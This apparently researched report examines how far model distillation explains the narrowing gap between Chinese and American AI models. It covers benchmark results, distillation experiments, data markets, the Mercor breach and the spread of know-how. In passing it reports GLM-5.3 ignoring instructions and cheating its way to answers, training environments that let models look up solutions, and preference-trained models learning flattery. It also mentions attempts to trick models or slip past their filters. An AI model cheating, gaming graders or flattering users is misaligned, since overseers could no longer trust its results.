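A high score on one test can give a misleading impression of a model's other abilities. The 1.5-billion-parameter student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9% to 9.3%, but GPT-4o did better on GPQA, where it scored 49.9%, and scored about twice as high as the student on a programming test.

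### Imitation compared with practice

DeepSeek also tested whether a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could learn as much without R1's examples. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. That model reached 47.0% on AIME, far below the distilled model's 72.6%.

The two results make it possible to calculate how much of the remaining distance to the teacher the examples covered:

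$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{S_{\text{distilled}} - S_{\text{own practice}}}{S_{\text{teacher}} - S_{\text{own practice}}}$$

where $S$ is a model's score. The share is 78% on AIME, 66% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, 47% on MATH and 43% on GPQA. The distilled model also needed far less computation than the one that practised alone, if one leaves out the cost of training R1.

The 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* offers a possible explanation. The researchers gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problems they solved at least once. Reinforcement learning made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model better at problems it could already solve occasionally, but did not expand the range of problems it could solve with enough attempts. Distillation from R1 did expand that range, because the teacher's examples contained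 ways of reasoning that the student had not used before.

These results probably overstate what a leading Chinese developer gains. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning worked poorly on its small models and much better on large ones. The large model behind R1 went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME through reinforcement learning alone. Moonshot and Z.ai train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which can gain much more from reinforcement learning than a small Qwen model can. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but going beyond current abilities may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

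Estimates based on broader sets of tasks are more modest than the AIME results. Epoch AI calculates that distilling R1 into Qwen models reduced the pre-training computation needed by several times on GPQA and by more than a hundred times on MATH, but it distrusts such a large difference between two tests. The evidence across many tests consists of the Olmo 3 result, which showed at most a sixfold saving in tokens, and GPT-5-mini, which human judges liked nearly as much as GPT-5. However, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

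### Why earlier copies disappointed

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether cheap imitations had almost caught up with ChatGPT, as many people in the industry then believed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, they trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The imitations had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, but these were often wrong. On tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, the imitations did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse.

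Narrow imitation worked much better. Training a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions like those in one test sharply raised its score on that test, bringing it close to ChatGPT's. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from building better base models than from collecting more conversations.

Several things had changed by 2025. The base models were much better, as the researchers had recommended. The examples were now worked solutions instead of finished chat replies, so student models could learn how to reach an answer as well as what one looks like. There were also far more examples. Epoch AI estimates that the R1 set contained around 4 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest set in the 2023 study. Developers also concentrated on mathematics and code, where software can check answers and discard the wrong ones.

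The 2023 finding about facts has held up better. A student model still gets most of its factual knowledge from its own pre-training, so the GPQA scores are lower for smaller students.

### Experiments with teachers behind an API

DeepSeek's student models could learn from R1's complete reasoning. A rival that queries Claude or GPT usually sees much less of the model's reasoning, so experiments on commercial models are more relevant to unauthorised distillation. Most of these experiments still use small student models.

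*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on outputs from three commercial models. It compared the resulting model with the original and with one trained only on questions and final answers. GSM8K is a set of school-level arithmetic word problems.

| Training of the student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
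| Worked solutions from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Worked solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The worked solutions helped greatly on the easy problems, but on the harder ones they added only one to five percentage points to what final answers alone achieved. Part of the GSM8K gain may also come from learning the answer format. Before training, the model scored below 1% on school arithmetic, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in the way the test required, and any clear examples would help with that.

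The researchers also varied how much of the teacher's output the student received. Students learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full reasoning, though still a useful amount, and they generally learned least from answers alone. Hiding the full reasoning therefore reduces how much a rival can copy but does not prevent copying, at least for simple mathematics.

Agent skills are difficult to transfer for a different reason: an agent faces a long series of situations that depend on its own earlier actions. A strong teacher rarely opens the wrong menu on a website, so recordings of its work contain few examples of getting back out of one, which a weak student will often need to do. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) studies this problem with small web agents and a teacher that is available only through queries. It also describes a "perplexity premium", a penalty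 for learning from text that is unlike what the student would write. (Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model.) A model can instead learn from its own successes, but the paper reports that a student with 4 billion parameters usually wasn't competent enough to do this on realistic web tasks. The paper's method keeps the frontier teacher and adapts its help to the situations the student actually reaches and the way the student writes.

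*EvoOPD* (November 2026) extends this idea by having the student try a task first. The teacher then reads the attempt and explains in ordinary text what went wrong. The method also changes what it asks the teacher as the student improves, since beginners and more advanced students benefit from different advice. This makes hidden token probabilities less of an obstacle, because a customer can buy written corrections through a normal API.

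The experiments suggest that reasoning on checkable problems transfers well if the student model is capable enough to follow it. Factual recall depends mostly on the student's pre-training, except on narrow topics that the examples cover thoroughly. Agent skills can transfer, but this takes more than training on recordings of successful attempts. The experiments provide less evidence on how students handle unfamiliar tasks. The best evidence on that comes from outside evaluations of finished Chinese models.

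### Limits that more answers don't remove

A developer can't do reinforcement learning on another model's answers, because the model in training has to make the attempts itself. Lambert notes in Interconnects that producing these attempts takes most of the computation, so the developer needs its own chips. He had expected arguments over distillation to fade for this reason. With a method like *EvoOPD*, the teacher model can correct the student's attempts, but the student must still make them.

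American developers can also keep a model to themselves or sell it only to chosen customers. This lets them decide how strong a model their rivals can distill from. But they also lose sales, and Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling API access soon.

A student model may not have to stay behind its teacher. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was better than the larger Claude Opus, in part because Anthropic had distilled Opus models into it so well. With quick iteration and good data, a student can pass an older teacher. But Anthropic owned both models and could use unreleased versions of Opus, which a foreign rival can't do.

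Benchmarks can make a distilled model look better than it is. If developers choose training examples that resemble well-known tests, the model may score well on those tests without being equally good at other work. Epoch AI gives this as one reason for caution about distilled models, and Lambert thinks Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look a little closer to the frontier than they are.

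### How the gap looks from outside

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests Chinese models on problems that their developers did not choose. CAISI (2026) found that, on the tests in DeepSeek's own report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on tests CAISI had selected in advance, it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was released eight months before V4.

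| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (moving programs to another language; not public) | 78% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; not public) | 79% | no result | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security challenges) | 71% | 32% | 32% |

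V4 came close to the best American model on the mathematics and science tests and on SWE-Bench Verified. It fell far behind on the two tests that were not public and on the security challenges, none of which DeepSeek had included in its own report. DeepSeek may have trained V4 for well-known tests or on similar problems. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same strengths and weaknesses. If OpenAI distilled it from a larger model, as Epoch AI believes it generally does with its mini models, this pattern may be typical of distilled models. It may also be typical of cheaper models however they were made. The scores are therefore not enough to tell whether DeepSeek trained V4 on the outputs of an American model.

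The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured as a percentage or in months. In July, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Chinese models were 6% behind in June, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a possible lag of up to nine months and listed a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese companies.

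A model can trail by a few percentage points on a test and still be a long time behind. On GPQA, V4 is only six points behind GPT-5.5, but it gets 2.5 times as many questions wrong (10% versus 4%). A test on which most models score above 90% leaves little room for a large gap. CAISI therefore combines its test results into a single scale, where every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4, so its odds are about twelve times as high. On tasks that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

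On Epoch AI's index, as SCSP reads it off a chart, the best American model scored about 142 in January 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 163 about a year and a half later, a rise of roughly 1.2 points a month. At that pace, the 5-point gap between Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in mid-2026 equals about four months of progress.

CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compare Chinese models with older American ones. In its July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI found the model similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to the later Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber abilities. UK AISI found that open-weight models trailed by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for most of 2025, and that GLM-5.2 reduced the lag to 4 to 7 months.

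| When | What is compared | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Best US and Chinese models | Epoch AI index | about 26 points |
| January 2025 | Best US and Chinese models | Epoch AI index | about 3 points |
| November 2025 | Best US and Chinese models | Epoch AI index | about 9 points (7 to 8 months) |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | CAISI | about 8 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | CAISI | about 6 months |
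| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | CAISI | about 4 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | Epoch AI index | 5 points (about 4 months) |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed greatly between 2023 and early 2025, widened during 2025 and probably narrowed again in the first half of 2026. Estimates since then have conflicted. Chinese models trail American ones on every test in the table.

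### One factor or the main reason

The US official who spoke to Reuters in November 2026 called distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among others such as engineering and data. The disagreement is partly about categories, because distilled answers are data and a developer that lists "data" separately may be counting some distillation under it. The factors also depend on one another. Suppose better engineering alone would improve a model by 4 points and distilled answers alone by 2, but both together would improve it by 10 because good engineers can make better use of the answers. The other 4 points require both. Distillation's contribution is then 6 points if measured by what the developer would lose without it, but 2 if measured by what it would achieve on its own.

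Lambert doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in Chinese companies' post-training, and doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. Anthropic's disclosures cover only one provider, and the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value, since developers use many of them to clean and rework data they already have. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have had a negligible effect on its next model. But he says distillation can bring very large gains in an area where a company hasn't yet built its own training methods. Distillation might therefore account for most of a company's progress in one skill and very little in another.

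CNAS regards distillation as a serious threat but explains why benchmark patterns can't prove its importance. Chinese models come closest to American ones on coding tests such as SWE-Bench Verified and trail by more on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. This could be because coding skill is easier to extract, or because Chinese companies, with few chips to spare, focused on skills that customers pay for.

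The official's claim does not fit the timing well, since the gap narrowed mostly before the largest known campaigns. The claim is more plausible for 2026, when Chinese models improved quickly in the agent and coding skills that those campaigns targeted. For the whole period, the evidence better supports the two people's weaker claim.

### A restricted model as a natural experiment

A cleaner comparison would involve a skill that an American model has but its developer doesn't sell. If Chinese models fell well behind on that skill but not on others, that would suggest they depended on American answers for the other skills. Offensive cyber work is close to such a skill, because Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations and sold Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone with safeguards that block advanced requests for help with attacks.

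The test results for Kimi K3, a model released in July 2026, looked like evidence of dependence. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never reached the most serious stage, running arbitrary code on the target. The best American models, which the institutes tested with safeguards off, reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

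The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this weakness to the White House's accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable. Anthropic's filters stop most answers about attacks, so training examples collected from Claude would contain very few such answers. Kimi K3 could then match American models on coding and general tasks without learning to write exploits.

GLM-5.2 fits this explanation less well. US agencies have also accused its developer, Z.ai, of distillation, yet CAISI found the model closer to the frontier in cyber skills than in overall ability. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which according to the company slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding flaws. It scored 54% on ExploitBench, the Chrome test that Kimi K3 had struggled with, but Mythos 5 scored much higher. In a separate timed test that Noahpinion describes, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development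 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

GLM-5.3 was therefore level with the restricted model at finding flaws and well behind at exploiting them. But it was far better at exploiting them than GLM-5.2, its predecessor, which scored 24% on ExploitBench when the British and American institutes tested it. The institutes and Z.ai may have run the benchmark differently, although their scores for the best American models are close (76% and 78%). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that both GLM models use the same 700-billion-parameter base, so the improvement, made within about two months, must have come mostly from post-training.

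Outside tests support a good part of Z.ai's account. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leaders. Some caution about the scores is warranted because GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes it getting some answers by cheating.

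Z.ai might have reached this level without using any answers from American models about attacks. Exploit writing suits reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an exploit works. The company attributes the skill to training in coding and describes GLM-5.3 as a coding model with "emergent cyber capabilities", according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The article also cites independent evidence for the coding gains. On FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects, GLM-5.3 ranked second behind Fable 5, while GLM-5.2 ranked fifth.

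However, Fable 5 does coding work for any customer. Finding a flaw is similar to ordinary code review, which Anthropic's safeguards may allow, so distilled coding answers could explain the near-parity on that test. Some requests about attacks may also have got past the filters, and Z.ai could have queried other companies' models. A rival could also have learned from Anthropic's announcements which skills were achievable and worth training.

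The comparison shows that Anthropic's restrictions did not keep this kind of capability scarce for long. GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The comparison also gives some reason to doubt that Chinese developers can learn only the skills that American companies sell, but it can't show how much of GLM-5.3's coding ability came from Z.ai's own training and how much may have come from a teacher model.

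### The same model, with and without the answers

A developer could settle the question by training the same base model twice, once with answers from American models and once without. Both runs would use the same number of chips, the same reinforcement learning and the same evaluation on unpublished tests. The developer could then apply the formula for the share of the gap closed directly to each skill, using the run without those answers in place of the model that practised alone.

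If researchers only remove the American answers from the second run, they measure what the company would lose immediately. But the company would look for substitutes. It might pay programmers, distil another Chinese model or use its own model to write examples. To estimate how much a ban would slow the company down, researchers would have to give the second run the best substitutes that the same budget could buy. They would also need to remove older American answers from the base model's pre-training data, where chatbot text is mixed in with ordinary web pages.

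CNAS thinks outsiders can't feasibly run a full-scale test, partly because the distilled answers are scattered across several American providers, and the cost could exceed $1 billion by 2027. Results might also go out of date, since using a teacher model to grade tasks that take 10 million tokens is very different from using it to grade tasks that take 10,000.

CNAS recommends smaller controlled experiments across several methods and model sizes. Olmo 3 would be a suitable student because its training data is public, so researchers could see which distilled examples the data already contains. An American company could supply the answers and count how many the student received. Researchers could then repeat the test with larger students to find out whether the gains shrink as the student approaches its teacher in size. Only the Chinese developers have the means to run the experiment on the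 models in dispute.

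## Whether data, training know-how and talent come with it

A company can use distillation to build a much better model and still be unable to make the next improvement alone. It may lack the data, training methods or experienced researchers that the original model's developer had. Model outputs help most with data, because every answer the company saves is a possible training example.

### Data that answers can replace

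A developer can partly recreate a competitor's training data by saving its model's answers. Toner suggests this might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means, though Sokhansanj doubts it.

A model's answers are the best replacement for solutions written by experts, which American developers pay a great deal for. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data, pays them up to $200 an hour and more than $1.5 million a day in total, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*. Once a developer has trained a model on such work, anyone who queries the model can get similar solutions, but they also get whatever the model learned badly.

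A rival can also use the teacher's ratings in place of human ratings, which are a cruder kind of data. *Feeding the machine*, an article on the data industry, explains that a model trained on people's preferences easily picks up tricks such as telling users they have made an excellent point, and is less likely to learn to check facts against reliable sources. A rival that uses the teacher as a grader may pass the same habits on to its student.

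Cleaning data is different because the rival has to supply its own text. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, cites figures of about 1.3% for the share of public web pages in Chinese and over 52% for the share in English. Much of the best Chinese writing is inside closed apps, while AI-written rewrites fill the open web. A strong model can filter out the rewrites but can't retrieve the writing inside the apps.

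### Data that stays with the provider

When a programmer rejects a model's suggestion, edits it and runs the program again, the provider may be able to record the whole sequence. A distiller sees only its own queries and the replies, not what millions of other customers asked for or which answers they kept.

Chinese developers pay high prices for records of this kind. According to 虎嗅网, one record of a real user's behaviour can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440), and a record of a complicated job across several software tools about 10,000 yuan. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (黄小艺 and 王兆洋, 2026) describes the founder of a profitable AI application company who asked a friend at DeepSeek about technical trends. The friend told him to stop making products and sell his data.

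A rival can produce some of these records itself by saving the sessions in which its engineers use an American model for their daily work. They show what skilled users asked, corrected and accepted, but cover only the rival's own kind of work, which is mostly programming.

Private business data is also out of reach, because the American developers often don't have it either. Companies are reluctant to hand over data that would help automate large parts of their business, so developers use firms like Mercor to hire their former employees, who know how the work is done. A distiller can learn from a model trained on reports written by a former banker, but not from the bank's files.

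The last important kind of data is the reinforcement learning environment, software in which a model can practise a task and a grader checks the result. In an example from Epoch AI, the model works in an imitation of Excel and has to turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. One such environment may support hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often contains just one.

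*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) argues that major gains in capability now come from spending more computing power on reinforcement learning, which has made environments more important. Mercor's own figures suggest that even a small set of tasks can improve a model. It reported that a large Qwen model, after further training on 1,928 tasks written by specialists, solved 27% of a separate set of 480 tasks on the first try, up from 16%. Mercor sells such tasks, so it had reason to publish a good result.

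Customers never see the environments in which a model was trained, but they can ask the model to write new ones, since an environment such as an imitation spreadsheet is only a program. Making sure that the grader rewards the right thing is harder. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments that the Chinese company Xiaomi published with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through the record of past changes to the code, which lets a model in training look up a solution instead of working it out. Having a model write the code makes environments cheaper to build, but somebody still has to find faults like this one.

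### China's weak data industry

CNAS reasoned that because China's expert-data industry is underdeveloped, Chinese developers may depend on distillation for such data. Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that the industry is underdeveloped more strongly than the claim that developers may depend on distillation.

Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in the spring, reports in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that they considered the domestic data industry poor in quality and often preferred to build data and environments themselves. 虎嗅网 puts China's total budget for high-end training data at one to two billion yuan a year ($150 million to $300 million). Mercor alone took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of large models, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026).

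虎嗅网 describes an order that shows how badly the Chinese system can work. A developer in Beijing paid 5 million yuan for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming, or 50 yuan each. The main contractor kept almost 40% and passed the work on at 30 yuan. A second contractor sold it to campus agents at 12 to 15 yuan, and the students who wrote the answers got 1.5 to 3 yuan. Since the buyer would inspect only 3% to 5% of the items, the contractors did the first 5% carefully and filled the rest with scripts.

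虎嗅网 partly reverses CNAS's explanation, treating distillation as a cause of the weak data industry as well as a way of coping with it. In its account, Chinese developers spent two years training on the outputs of stronger models, both closed and open, because this was cheap and could bring a model to 80% or 90% of frontier performance, so hardly anyone invested in networks of experts or in environments. When American companies tightened access in 2026, the developers had large budgets but too few competent suppliers.

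Chinese developers also had sources of training data that CNAS's inference leaves out. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises a *Forbes* report that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. SemiAnalysis believes that training environments from one of these firms, Surge AI, played a major role in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. If that is right, part of the progress that US officials attribute to distillation came from data that American companies sold openly.

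The $500 million figure is uncertain. *Forbes* got it from two entrepreneurs, who attributed it to executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it is larger than 虎嗅网's estimate of all Chinese spending on high-end data. It may include simpler labelling work. The disclosed deals are also much smaller. Citing the same *Forbes* article, the newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor gets about 2% of its revenue from Chinese developers and that a competitor, AfterQuery, gets at least $50 million from them. Based on Mercor's sales this year, its 2% is perhaps $30 million annually, so the two companies together account for about a sixth of the $500 million.

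Buying data sometimes amounts to distilling a model. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese data companies have used large numbers of accounts to collect long reasoning traces from foreign closed models and from strong open ones, then cleaned the traces and sold them as premium data. Some of the companies made tens of millions of yuan this way in a few months. A developer could therefore have trained on an American model's outputs without querying the model, and perhaps without knowing it had done so.

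China's training-data industry is growing quickly. UniPat, a data company less than a year old, was reportedly in talks in September to raise money at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms that pay teachers, engineers and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan per task, according to Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). In June, the National Data Administration called for experts to do more of this work. Outsiders know little about how good the results are, and Wu et al. (2025) point out in *Global data empires* that there is hardly any empirical research on data annotation in China. But if answers from American models became unavailable, Chinese developers could at least pay for data at home.

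### How Mercor's data leaked

Mercor is also the best recent example of training data leaking without anyone querying a model. The company's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so its computers held material for several competing developers. In March 2026 attackers broke in through a program or service that the company used, a method called a software supply-chain attack, and took the four terabytes that Toner mentioned to the Senate.

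Mercor confirmed the breach. The attackers may have obtained customers' datasets and information about their secret projects, according to unconfirmed reports cited in OODA Loop's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Meta stopped working with Mercor and had not resumed by July.

A rival can learn things from a stolen dataset that it can't learn from a model's answers. The dataset may include the questions a developer chose to ask, the instructions it gave its experts and the rules for marking their work. Together these indicate which skills the developer is trying to improve and what it considers a good answer. Toner thinks much of the stolen data could be used to train advanced models. Kannegieter goes further in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* and treats the American advantage in specialised data as rapidly disappearing.

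Ordinary business may matter more than theft here. EconoTimes reports that ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold programming environments to Alibaba, and that ChinaTalk named eight other American companies in connection with work for Chinese developers. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to serve Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The founders of two competitors, Scale AI and Micro1, have attacked these sales. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that Mercor's chief executive denies that the company helps anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

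Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that US policymakers restrict chips but ignore the companies that sell training data, and that they could stop the sales under existing law. The complaint is fair on grounds of consistency, because it is odd for a government to treat buying Claude's answers as a national security threat while letting the same buyer order custom training tasks from a company that also works for Anthropic.

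### What answers reveal about how a model was made

Training know-how is much harder to get from a model's outputs, although a few facts about the model's design do leak. The clearest example uses simple linear algebra.

Just before a language model chooses a token, it holds a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. It multiplies this list, $h$, by a fixed table of weights, $W$, to get a score for each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary:

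$$z = W h$$

A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 5,000. Each list of scores then has 100,000 entries, but every list is a weighted sum of the same 5,000 columns of $W$. Someone who collects 6,000 lists will find that only 5,000 are independent and the rest are combinations of those. The number of independent lists normally equals the model's width.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered limited facts of this kind from commercial APIs. Their method needs scores or probabilities, but customers now get few or none of them. A rival that receives only text can't use the method.

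Outsiders can still make rougher guesses from a model's text and speed. Epoch AI estimated the size of OpenAI's mini models from how fast they run. Analysts also compare the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often, and use the results to build something like a family tree. One tree suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight this evidence deserves, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic might have trained its models on DeepSeek's outputs.

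A rival that knew a model's exact size and family would still lack most of what its developer knows. Many different training recipes could produce a model that writes the same bash script, so a rival can't identify the recipe from the script. Failed experiments are even harder to recover. If a developer tried ten mixtures of training data and kept one, the released model's answers hold no record of the other nine, and a rival may have to try some of them again.

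Asking the model about its training won't help much either. It can describe that training only if its developer included the information in the training text or supplies it with the query, and a company with secrets to protect has good reason to avoid both.

### Knowing that something works

A released model gives other developers valuable research information by showing that its capabilities are achievable. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one developer makes a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put serious effort into repeating it.

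Suppose a research project costs $10 million, would be worth $50 million if it succeeded, and has a 10% chance of success. The expected return is $5 million, half the cost, so a careful company won't start. If a competitor then shows that the idea works, the chance of success might rise to 80% and the expected return to $40 million. The project is now clearly worth funding, even though the company has learned nothing more about how to do it.

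AlphaFold 2 is the clearer of Epoch AI's two examples. When academics set out to reproduce Google DeepMind's protein model, they knew its general design but not the specific architecture, the training objective or the tricks that made training work. Their model, RoseTTAFold, came out seven months after DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, on the same day that DeepMind published its full description. On a standard measure of how well a predicted shape matches the real one, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. RoseTTAFold was therefore twice as far from a perfect score, though it probably used about half the computing power.

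Reasoning models spread even faster. Several companies released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes using several times less computing power. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI showed o1, but OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking o1 into revealing its reasoning. R1 could therefore owe something to OpenAI's outputs as well as to the knowledge that such a model was possible.

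Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. A company that understood a new method the day it was released would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. Epoch AI also cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. The benefit is real but modest, and market value is an awkward measure of what a firm has learned.

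### The comparison with advanced weapons

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons are hard to imitate because much of the knowledge behind them is tacit. If AI models were like fighter aircraft in this respect, American developers could worry less about copying.

The comparison works well for chips. Toner notes that stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to TSMC. The comparison also fits some of the engineering in large training runs, such as DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips.

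The comparison with reverse-engineering hardware works badly for the finished model. An engineer who copies a jet engine has to discover how to make each part, and an engine with one bad part may not run. A distiller can skip that step, because training a student model on the teacher's answers doesn't require understanding why the teacher gives them. The distiller can also put a new question to the original at any time, for a few cents, and compare the two models' answers, whereas nobody can test a copied aircraft against the original that way.

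A rival that trains on another model's outputs can acquire a capability without the know-how behind it, which is much less common with weapons. The missing know-how becomes a problem when the rival wants to surpass that model, or when the model is no longer available.

### Hiring, publication and theft

Know-how mostly spreads by other routes, which carry different parts of it.

| Route | What it can carry | What it usually leaves out | Example |
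|---|---|---|---|
| Buying answers | Skills that appear in finished work | Recipes and failed experiments | The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed |
| Hiring | Recipes, judgement and memories of what failed | The old employer's code, data and chips | Researchers who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral |
| Publication | Methods that worked, sometimes with code or weights | Most failures and many practical details | DeepSeek's papers |
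| Theft | Exact files and private messages | The skill to use them | The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI |

Of these routes, hiring transfers the most know-how, because an experienced researcher can tell a new employer which ideas aren't worth trying. It is also the hardest to police, because researchers still remember secrets after they leave.

This traffic also runs from China to the United States. Hsiao (2026) observes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Researchers also move from universities, which have few chips, to the companies that have the most. Epoch AI concludes that spillovers don't clearly favour the lagging country. A secretive leader might gain more from them than it loses, at least while its rivals keep publishing.

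### Who builds China's models

Visitors' accounts suggest that not many leading researchers at Chinese developers have worked at American companies, which is some evidence that the developers do not depend on know-how from those companies. Lambert found that a large share of the core contributors at the Chinese developers are students. Interconnected (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes interns who stay for one or two years and have the same access to data and chips as full-time staff. Their average age is in the mid-twenties, and most attended Chinese universities and have never studied abroad. According to Lambert, the leading American companies offer few internships, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer none.

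Some people do return. Lambert interviewed a member of the team behind Ant Group's Ling models who had spent 11 years in the United States as a software engineer at Microsoft and Square. He went back during the pandemic to be near his family and worked on open-source software before joining the Ling team. His experience is surely useful, but it isn't the inside knowledge of frontier training that American companies worry about losing.

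Movement in the other direction probably still favours the United States. Epoch AI writes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and thinks pay is part of the reason. A junior research scientist earns roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salary is about twice as high even after adjusting for prices. But China trains so many engineers that it can lose many of them and still staff its laboratories.

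Chinese researchers have also produced methods that others adopted. Epoch AI mentions two from DeepSeek. Multi-head latent attention compresses what a model has to remember about earlier tokens, so that long texts take up less memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at one problem, and the training software compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average for the group:

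$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

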